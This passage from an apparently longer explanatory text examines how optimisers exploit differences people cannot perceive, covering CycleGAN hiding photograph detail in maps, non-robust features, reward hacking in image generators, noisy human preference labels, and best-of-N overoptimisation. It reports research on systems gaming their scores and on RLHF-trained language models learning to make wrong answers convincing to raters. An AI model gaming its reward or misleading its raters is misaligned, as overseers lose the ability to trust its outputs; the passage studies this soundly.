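Real work always uses resources. A robot uses electricity and wears out, and a search uses computing time, so it is fair to object that no machine would polish a room forever. If each minute of work carries even a tiny penalty, the approval-seeking robot is no longer indifferent between stopping at 4.6 hours and carrying on, because it does better by stopping.

A cost can limit further improvement only if the objective includes it. In Hex, extra moves used time and electricity, but AlphaZero's reward counted neither. Similarly, an owner's electricity bill, however large, gives a cleaning robot no reason to stop if the robot's score leaves it out.

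Costs do stop the dust-counting robot, but its stopping time, ln(1/c), depends only on how quickly the dirt comes off and the hourly cost c, not on what the owner can see. It would stop exactly at the perceptual threshold only if c were 0.01. If c is higher, the robot leaves dirt that the owner can see, and if c is lower, it keeps cleaning after the owner has stopped noticing. Each tenfold fall in c adds ln(10), or about 2.3, hours of cleaning.

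The same holds for a program that is searching for the best answer. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the standard rule, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991. The value of a further computation is the improvement it is expected to bring to the final decision, minus its cost, and the program should stop when no computation has a positive value. Hay and colleagues prove a limit on how long an ideal program of this kind will continue:

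average number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / c

The value of perfect information is how much better the program would do, on average, if it knew the true value of every option before choosing. If that is 0.01 and each computation carries a penalty of 0.0001, the program will run at most 100 computations on average. If the penalty falls to 0.00001, the limit rises to 1,000. But if the objective gives every option the same score, as when a person does the scoring and they all look equally good, the value of perfect information and the limit are both zero. The program should then choose at once, however small the penalty becomes.

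This limit applies to the average, and a single run can last much longer. Hay and colleagues describe a program that compares two options, one with a known 50% chance of success and one whose chance is either a third or two thirds. If simulations of the uncertain option keep alternating between success and failure, the evidence stays balanced and continuing may still be worthwhile.

The cost of AI work has been falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that the price of a given level of language-model performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. It also cites Erol and colleagues, who put the yearly fall in the cost of a correct answer at a factor of 24.5 on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23 on another. If the cost of the dust-counting robot's time fell at these two rates, its cleaning time would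 grow by 3.2 or 1.2 hours each year, but the owner would still see no improvement after the first 4.6 hours.

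## Systems that have optimised differences no person could see

The dust-counting robot keeps cleaning a room that already looks spotless because its score is still changing. Similarly, researchers have found several neural networks that improved their scores on image tasks by producing or relying on patterns too faint for people to notice. The cases differ in whether those patterns were of any value to the people using the network.

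### A photograph stored in a map

The CycleGAN system turns images of one kind into images of another. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs.

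Nobody had matched the photographs to the maps, so training could not compare a generated map with the correct one. It relied on two substitutes. Further networks, called discriminators, learned to tell generated images from real ones, and F and G lost marks for images that did not look real. The system also had to be able to undo its own work, for example by turning a photograph into a map and then back into the same photograph:

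reconstruction loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, and the bars measure the difference between two images. The goal of training is to minimise this loss.

One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. F turned it into a map in which the roof was solid grey, but when G turned that map back into a photograph, the dots reappeared in the right places. Chu and colleagues saw similar results with nearly every photograph they tried.

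The loss rewards a faint pattern in the map because a map leaves out much of the photograph's detail. Two photographs that differ only in the dots on a roof should give the same map. But if F gave them the same map, G would produce the same photograph from both and get at least one wrong. Any difference between the maps that G can detect lowers the loss. Drawing the dots on the map would make it look less like a real map, which the discriminators would penalise. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels lets G distinguish the photographs while largely avoiding that penalty.

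To look for the pattern, Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the maps, which revealed fine texture, absent from real maps, in areas that had seemed blank. They then added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed. The damage was close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice. Saving a map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied gradually across the map, did little harm. G therefore got most of its information from fine, faint variation and little from the roads and buildings that people see.

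In another test, they pasted a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one of the changes to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code was specific to the picture.

The faint pattern carried information about the photograph and lowered the loss, but it didn't make the map more useful to people. It also made the system fragile. Chu and colleagues could imperceptibly adjust almost any map so that G produced a photograph of their choosing. The adjustment they needed got smaller as training went on, which suggests that G was becoming more sensitive to faint signals while F was learning to produce them.

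### Patterns that predict a label

In CycleGAN, training created the invisible pattern. Ordinary photographs also contain such patterns, and an image classifier, a network that labels images with words such as "dog" or "cat", can learn to use them.

A tiny, carefully chosen change to a photograph can make a classifier confidently mislabel it, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example, and many had treated it as a malfunction. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that classifiers rely on "non-robust features", which are patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

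Suppose there are two classes, with y = +1 for dogs and y = −1 for cats. A feature f is any calculation that takes an image x and returns a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

Now suppose that an opponent may add a small change δ to each image and picks the one that does the most damage. A useful feature is non-robust if

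average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) < 0

so that it now points to the wrong class on average. Strictly, this defines fragility and not invisibility. But the allowed changes are too small to alter what people see, so a feature that they can reverse is unlikely to be one that people go by.

To test whether non-robust features are enough to recognise objects, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels didn't match what the pictures showed. For example, they might take a photograph of a dog, pick the label "cat" at random, alter the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled the photograph "cat", and then record "cat" as the correct answer. To a person, the altered photograph still looks like an ordinary picture of a dog. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

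On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

The alterations might have added faint traces of visible cat features. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses the problem by using a fixed rule to choose the new labels, such as labelling every dog a cat and every cat a deer. A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would then call every real dog a cat and do worse than guessing. The classifier trained in this version still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset.

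Ordinary training doesn't discourage the use of such features, since its loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label. Medical images contain such features too. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of small medical images. On one set of tissue images, a classifier that had learned only from non-robust features scored 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%.

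Mouton and colleagues also trained classifiers to resist small changes, which discourages them from using non-robust features. On the tissue images this lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%, so the invisible features had been improving accuracy. But when the test images were corrupted, for example with blur or noise, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 24.89% and the resistant one's only to 45.78%. In four of the five sets, the ordinary classifier did better on clean images and the resistant one did better on corrupted images. A hospital would benefit from the invisible features only while its images stayed close to those used in training.

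"Invisible" may be slightly too strong. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that "subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception". A difference below the perceptual threshold can still shift people's answers a little, as the single photons did. Even so, nobody would learn what a cat is from the relabelled photographs.

### A real signal or one model's mistake

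Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute that these features are real. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they argue that a truly useful feature should help under many kinds of training. They made image sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and used each to train networks in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels, and in one of them the network filled in missing parts of an image. For each method, they divided the resulting accuracy by its accuracy with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

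This sets a higher standard than Ilyas and colleagues did, but their result still stands. A shortcut that correctly labels new photographs still raises a classifier's score, so a classifier trained with labels will learn to use it. The finding matters more for what the classifier has learned, which may be of little use except for assigning those labels.

A more direct challenge came from Preetum Nakkiran, who in 2019 built adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. New classifiers trained on ordinary adversarial examples scored 62.0% with random labels, close to the result of Ilyas and colleagues, and 33.4% with the fixed rule, somewhat below theirs. Those trained on examples of Nakkiran's kind scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the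 same as guessing. A person would see mislabelled but otherwise normal pictures in either case, though only the ordinary adversarial examples helped a network much in learning to recognise real objects.

Crawford and colleagues call changes of the second kind adversarial bugs. To detect them, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points and measured how far an altered image moved the copies' average output. They divided this by the usual distance between the copies' outputs for genuine images of the two classes involved. A result near 1 means the copies also classify the image as a different object, so the change probably uses a feature of the data. A result near 0 means the change exploits a quirk of the network under attack.

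The balance depended on how large the changes could be. When each colour value could move by at most 1 step out of 255, 64.3% of the successful alterations had a result below 0.1. The share was 39.6% at 3 steps, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. Both explanations of adversarial examples are therefore partly right, and for this network the smallest changes were the most likely to exploit its mistakes.

Even a feature that usually helps a classifier can mislead it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to resist small changes to an image, using 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary classifier alone was right on 5,002 of them, and the resistant one alone on 2,140. When the researchers removed the finest detail from those 2,140 photographs, the ordinary classifier got up to 31.8% of them right. Any disturbance would probably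 have produced some of that recovery, because the classifier had been wrong on all of them and could only improve. But the result suggests that fine detail caused at least some of the errors.

### Scores that a tiny change can move

Unlike a classifier, an image generator makes images, so training can teach it to add tiny changes that raise its score. Developers often train generators against a preference score from an image reward model. Some training methods compute the gradient of this score with respect to every pixel and pass it back into the generator. This resembles how researchers make adversarial examples, except that the target is the reward model.

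Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, suggest that the danger is greatest where the score is "sharp", meaning that a small change to the image moves it a long way. They measure sharpness as follows:

S = average of [ r(x) − lowest r(x + ε) over all changes ε no larger than ρ ]

Here r(x) is the score of image x, and ρ is the size of the largest change that counts as small. If a picture scores 30 and the most damaging small change lowers this to 29.9, its sharpness is 0.1. If a change of the same size lowers the score to 22, the sharpness is 8, and most of that difference is unlikely to reflect anything a viewer would care about. Kim and Sim estimate the most damaging change by taking one step of length ρ in the direction in which the score falls fastest, rather than searching every possible change.

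Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, against a preference score called HPSv2. During training they tracked sharpness, meaning how sharply HPSv2 changed around the generated pictures, along with two preference scores not used in the training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so pictures tended to do worse on these scores when HPSv2 was sharper around them. PickScore and ImageReward, used here in place of human judges, are also models trained on human choices and may share some of HPSv2's mistakes. The correlations were also measured over the course of training, when sharpness and quality could both have changed for some other reason.

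A second experiment gives some evidence about cause. Kim and Sim trained generators on a "flattened" score, which gives each picture roughly the lowest score found among its near neighbours, so that a gain counts only if it survives small changes. With one training method, ordinary training raised the HPS score from 24.02 to 25.59 while PickScore slipped from 21.02 to 20.96. Training on the flattened score raised HPS to 26.67 and PickScore to 21.12. These gains are encouraging but a little puzzling, because ordinary training should have reached the higher HPS score if it had mainly been exploiting errors in HPSv2. Some of the benefit may come from steadier training. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare pictures, but they say this study was too small to settle the matter.

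An invisible change that raises a score can therefore carry real information about the task, as the features in the tissue images did, or it can exploit an error in the scorer. Neither looking at the output nor measuring sharpness alone can distinguish the two, because the most damaging small change can reverse a real non-robust feature as well as a mistaken one. Crawford and colleagues did find that adversarial bugs occur in unusually sharp regions, but they tested this with changes in random directions, which real features withstood better than the bugs did.

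A better check uses evidence that the optimiser had no chance to fit. Ilyas and colleagues tested their classifiers on new photographs with true labels, and for a medical image the later diagnosis could serve the same purpose. A preference score has no correct answer to be checked against. Its developers can compare it with other scorers or ask people, but people cannot judge a difference they can't see, and the other scorers may make the same errors.

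### When the changes become visible

If an invisible change raises a preference score and a larger change of the same kind raises it further, training will tend to enlarge the change until it is easy to see.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, recorded what may be such a transition. They trained an image generator only on its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its description. In their tests, CLIP scores agreed with people's preferences between images 60% of the time. They also tracked two preference scores, HPS and HP, which agreed 73% and 88% of the time.

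| Change from the original model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

By step 200 the CLIP score had clearly risen and the two preference scores had hardly moved. Both preference scores fell over the next 200 steps. Ba and colleagues report that pictures look only slightly abnormal when this kind of failure begins, and that training is hard to rescue once the failure is well under way. They therefore use a separate AI model to look for early signs. When it finds them, they drop the faulty score and return to an earlier version of the generator.

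The damage appears sooner with some scores than with others. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro against several scores for about 3,000 steps each. With HPS alone, the measures of quality began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The pictures' colours had become vivid and over-saturated, which HPS tends to favour. With every score they tried, the generator also produced distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one picture, a human body merged with a bear's head.

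To find out why the scores allowed this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which one had obvious defects and the other had none. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is no better than chance in a sample of that size. Grounding DINO, a program that checks whether the requested objects are present, gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Because deformities often leave Grounding DINO's score unchanged, training against it does little to remove them. Where HPS scores the defective image higher, training against it encourages defects.

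When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with a score that detects the unrealistic details HPS misses, the pictures' realism, as judged by the AI model GPT-4o, rose from 0.45 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their rating for beauty fell from 0.61 to 0.55, partly because the colours became less vivid.

Stronger generators have the same problem, a form of over-optimisation also found in language models. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone. The score kept rising, but picture quality soon levelled off and then got worse. Some preference scores encouraged unrequested garbled text, or a photographic look in pictures meant to be cartoons.

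Ban and colleagues then added checks for whether each picture contained what the user had asked for, along with detectors for the known defects. If a detector finds a defect, it cancels any positive preference reward for that picture. A picture without defects earns nothing extra, so the generator cannot raise its score merely by passing the detectors. In blind votes by users, the resulting model gained 69 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Users could therefore still see improvements that the preference score alone had not produced. But people wrote the detectors for defects they had already noticed, so a change that exploits the score and is too slight for people to perceive could still earn its full reward.

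## What human ratings can say about the best answers

Reward models for text, like preference scores for pictures, usually learn from people's choices between two options. Among the best answers, the scores depend on what people do when they see no difference and on the formula that turns their choices into numbers.

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives every answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

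P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Inverting it shows that if a share p of raters choose A, the score gap that fits their choices is ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Share of raters choosing A | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | no finite value |

Training finds these gaps by minimising a loss, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write as follows:

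loss = average of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

For a single pair of answers, the slope of this loss is the share of votes the model predicts for A minus the share A received. Training therefore widens the gap when the model predicts too few votes for A, narrows it when the model predicts too many, and stops when the two shares match.

If raters cannot choose between two answers, their votes split evenly and training brings the gap between the answers' scores to zero, however much the answers differ. If every rater chooses answer A, training keeps widening the gap, because the predicted share of votes for A approaches 100% without reaching it. Widening the gap from 5 to 10 still cuts the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005. Real training ends after a limited number of steps, so the gap stays finite, but its size may depend more on when training stopped than on how much better A is.

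The formula also has no maximum score. It uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of its predictions. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that a reward model learns to rank two answers without learning what makes an answer good in an absolute sense. Unlike a pass/fail inspection, a set of comparisons doesn't define a point at which the work is finished.

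### Ties in the labels

An even split can only appear if several people judge the same pair, and many datasets have one judgement per pair. A single vote always looks unanimous, even if the rater tossed a coin. If the model could set each answer's score separately, it would widen the gap between those two scores without limit too. A neural network partly avoids this because it scores every answer with the same parameters, so random votes on similar pairs tend to cancel out, though rarely exactly. With n coin tosses, the fitted gap has a standard error of about 2/√n, so 100 tosses will typically leave a gap of around 0.2 in one direction or the other.

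Raters could report a tie instead, but the Bradley–Terry model gives ties a probability of zero. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two ways to handle them. One counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls the estimated gap between the two answers towards zero. The other, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, adds a threshold to the model and treats any smaller perceived difference as a tie. This is close to Luce's semiorder with randomness added.

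As with the cups of coffee, two items with different scores can tie in such a model. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic function with a curve that can have flat stretches, so the model can predict an even split between two such items. The paper recommends ranking items by their predicted success against all the others rather than by their raw scores. A developer who trained a language model on those raw scores would be rewarding differences between answers that the fitted model predicts would tie.

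### How a plateau becomes a slope

Suppose raters must choose between two equally good answers, and the only difference they can see is that one is 100 words longer. They pick the longer one 55% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. Its fitted score is then ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 higher, so the score rises with length even though quality does not.

Further training can greatly amplify this slight preference for longer answers. Under the usual training objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.20 / β). When β is 0.05, that factor is about 55, so a model that wrote the longer answer half the time before training would write it 98% of the time afterwards.

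The slope can also continue past the range of answers that people saw. If every comparison was between a 200-word answer and a 300-word one, the network might learn to add 0.20 to the score for each extra 100 words. It would then score an 800-word answer 1.0 higher than a 300-word one. To learn where more length stops helping, the network would need comparisons in which raters rejected answers that were too long.

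More votes of the same kind would confirm the 55% figure, but they would not show whether the longer answers were imperceptibly better or the raters were using length to break ties, because both explanations produce the same labels.

Reward models learn to favour length, though how strongly depends on their training data. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 human comparisons and trained one reward model on the English part and another on the multilingual part. They tested both on pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. When both answers were concise, the English model scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the incorrect answer was wordy, and to 54.9% when the wordy answer also had headings, bold type and lists. The multilingual model's rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3% when the incorrect answer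 was wordy.

Reward models can favor longer answers even when the raters aren't biased towards length. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after randomly swapping some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. With the original labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16. Swapping half the labels leaves no information about preference, so the scores should have been unrelated to length, but the correlation rose to 0.39.

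The slope may have been very gentle, because a correlation only describes how closely scores follow length. But best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 requests and used the model trained on random labels to select the best. The selected answers' scores rose as the number of answers to choose from increased, but a reward model trained on the original labels rated them no higher than answers drawn at random.

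### How consistent people are on close calls

Researchers can ask people to make the same comparison twice to test whether real labels on close calls resemble coin tosses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that drew on stored facts about the user and one that did not. Ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

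| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These rates make people seem less consistent than they are. Ignoring ties, someone with an 80% chance of picking the same answer each time will agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. By the same calculation, the 58.6% for slight preferences corresponds to picking one answer about 71% of the time. But the sample is so small that 17 agreements out of 29 could be chance, as could the difference between slight and strong preferences. An AI model had also selected pairs with substantial differences, so the closest calls were probably missing.

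The researchers dropped the slight preferences and built their reward model on the 291 clear ones. This makes the labels more reliable, but the model's scores on close calls are then extrapolated from easier cases.

In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares AI-generated research ideas, two human raters gave the same verdict only 44.0% of the time, but they gave opposite verdicts just 10.0% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one rater saw a tie and the other saw a winner. If the rater who saw a tie had been forced to choose, many of those ties would have become votes for one idea.

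In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate each pair of answers from −3 to 3, with no 0 option, so a rater who saw no difference between two valid answers still had to record a slight preference, −1 or +1. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. For example, two ratings of +1 and one of −1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0. They published the pairs that came out at 0 but left them out of the reward models' training data, which therefore lacked the most direct evidence of ties.

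This procedure can also turn a tie into an apparent preference. If five raters each choose −1 or +1 at random, at least three must agree, so the rule always records a slight preference. If both choices are equally likely, these labels will roughly cancel over many pairs. But if each rater has a 55% chance of favouring the longer answer, the majority will favour it 59% of the time, and the fitted gap will grow from 0.20 to 0.38.

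Raters also differed in what they counted as "slight". Ratings from the company that handled the general, science and programming tasks clustered around −2 and +2, while those from the company that handled the multilingual tasks clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its raters to give firmer judgements, but the multilingual requests may also have been easier, with smaller differences between the answers.

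Some ratings may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a rater who had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the result does not mean that most ratings reflect no preference. They also accept that people probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

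More worryingly, they found that inconsistency can come with a bias. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. If inconsistent ratings lean in one direction, collecting more of them will not average the error away.

Asking raters to justify their choices seems to be a poor way to find out which ones they meant. Wu asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People didn't notice the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, since the page no longer showed the two answers side by side and people may have forgotten the wording.

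### Reward models on answers of similar quality

Researchers need many ratings of each answer to find out how reward models treat answers that people rate about equally, because an average of three ratings is too noisy. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 50 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and had 25 people rate each of 15 answers to every request. They also collected 12,500 judgements comparing answers in pairs. They then compared the human ratings with scores from six leading reward models, 56 language models and four AI judges.

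All three kinds of score tracked the human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, which would lead training to overvalue some of them.

Some of that drop is statistical. Once the clearly good and clearly bad answers are removed, the remaining human averages differ little, and chance accounts for more of the difference. Even a perfect scorer would correlate less with the human averages in such a group. The scores are therefore a poor guide to human opinion in this range, but the drop doesn't show how much of the problem lies in the reward models.

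Questions with several equally correct answers give a cleaner test. *RewardBench 2* includes 102 of them, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The test checks whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored between 67.2 and 90.6 out of 100 on this part.

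A model can pass this test and still score "red" above "green", because the test only requires the spread among correct answers to be smaller than the gap between correct and incorrect ones. Training would then favour "red", though nobody thinks it is a better answer.

The closest comparisons, where raters' labels are least certain, can change the reward model most. Each comparison's effect on the gap between the two answers' scores is 1 minus the probability that the model already assigns to the rater's choice. That effect is 0.5 when the scores are equal, but only 0.007 when the chosen answer is 5 points ahead.

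Wu tested this by reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing those with the largest score gaps changed how the smaller of two reward models ranked 23% of pairs, compared with 40% when the labels with the smallest gaps were reversed. The experiment probably overstates the harm from ordinary ties, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas raters who are guessing would get about half of them right. Even so, it suggests that a reward model's overall accuracy depends on labels that raters find hardest to give.

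### Whether better-equipped raters can see further

Many errors in AI answers are visible to someone who looks hard enough, so some of these limits come from raters' working conditions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training on ratings can make wrong answers more convincing. Raters had three to ten minutes per answer, and the share of wrong answers they approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on a reading task and 18.3 points on a programming task after such training. With more time, better tools or greater expertise, raters might notice differences that their ratings had missed.

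Raters can become slightly more accurate with a modest amount of extra effort. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that breaks two long answers into separate claims and links the ones that match. In a study with 160 people, the display raised accuracy by 4.7%, and by 6.4% among those who were unsure, while adding 18 seconds to each comparison. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the labels in an existing dataset, so people may partly have become better at predicting what other raters chose. Shi and colleagues also say that the display does not suit judgements of tone, style or coherence, where many of the differences between two excellent essays are likely to lie.

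The effect of AI assistance is easier to measure in fact-checking, which has right answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and focused on 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker was unsure. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly, and unaided people judged 69.3% correctly. Showing people the search results and quotations the AI had found raised their accuracy to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts did not reliably improve accuracy further, because people did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong.

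This was the only one of nine kinds of assistance to produce a statistically significant gain, so luck may explain part of it. Practice improved accuracy more than the assistant did. Across the full set of 1,918 sentences, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. By then, the evidence alone no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate.

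Expertise is harder to judge, partly because experts are hard to recruit. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence was singular or plural. Online workers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5%, and the other online workers scored 69.0%. Local students of the subject scored 80.8%. The paper suggests that the recruitment site did not make clear that "English language" expertise meant linguistics.

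Trained people can also agree about replies that a crowd disagrees about. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) gives examples in which one online worker thought a reply validated someone's feelings and another thought it dismissed them. The experts who rated the same conversations never contradicted each other in this way.

Written guidance does not remove the need for personal judgement. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe a medical question where accuracy, reassurance and referral to a doctor favour different answers. All three are good principles, but raters who rank them differently will choose different answers. In two safety datasets, they found that raters often made these judgements arbitrarily.

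Giving raters more time, evidence and training helps most when there is something to find, such as a false claim or a bug. If two metaphors about time are equally good, a rater won't find a better one after a week of study, but will still pick one if forced to choose. Advice written by a model may then determine which one the rater picks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that online workers given a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task were drawn towards them. The study did not test specialists, who might resist more. If raters follow such suggestions, a reward model trained on their choices will learn the other model's leanings as if they were human preferences.

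## What happens to true quality when a learned reward is pushed further

A reward model often gives different scores to answers that people like equally, so there is nearly always a higher score for search or training to reach. Whether the work improves as the score rises depends on how much of the remaining difference in score comes from true quality rather than error.

### Choosing the best of 100 answers

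Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a request, and the reward model's score S for each answer is its true quality Q plus an error E:

S = Q + E

Quality and error are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with mean zero and standard deviations σ for quality and τ for error. The aim is to find the average quality of the answer that best-of-N sampling chooses.

The first step is to find the top score. For n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the expected value of the largest is a special case of a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

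m(n) = n × ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x, so the formula covers every way one draw can land at x while the other n − 1 fall below it. For 100 draws, m is 2.51. Since the scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), the top score averages 2.51 × √(σ² + τ²).

The next step is to find how much of that score is quality. Split Q into a multiple of the score, kS, and a remainder, Q − kS. The covariance between the remainder and the score is σ² − k(σ² + τ²), which is zero when k = σ²/(σ² + τ²). Normal variables of this kind with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages zero even for the answer with the top score. This gives

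expected quality of an answer with score s = s × σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the same formula and show that it also holds approximately for errors that stay within narrow limits. Multiplying it by the expected top score gives the true gain over an average answer:

true gain = m(n) × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

The table applies this to the best of 100 answers, with the error's standard deviation τ fixed at 1.

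| Spread of quality (σ) | Gain in score | True gain | Gain if the score had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 0.3 | 2.62 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.52 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

The last row describes a model whose answers are nearly all good. The score still rises by 2.52, but 99% of that rise is error. Even a perfect score would improve quality by only 0.25, and the noisy score achieves only a tenth of that. This fraction equals the correlation between score and quality, which is 0.71 in the first row and 0.10 in the last. The reward model's errors are the same size in every row, so its score can become a poor measure of quality simply because the answers have improved.

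Searching harder helps very little. With 10,000 answers instead of 100, the gain in score in the last row rises to 3.87 and the true gain rises to 0.038. When errors are independent and normally distributed, true quality never falls as the search widens, so the work can get worse only if the errors are of some other kind.

Rare, large errors in the reward can make true quality fall as the search widens. Suppose that, in the first row's case, one answer in a thousand has a quirk that adds 10 to its score and is unrelated to its quality. A search of 100 answers includes a quirky one about 10% of the time, and the average true gain is 1.6. A search of 2,000 includes one 86% of the time, and a quirky answer wins almost regardless of its quality, so the average true gain falls to about 0.65. With 10,000 answers, it recovers to about 1.1 because the search can pick the best of several quirky ones.

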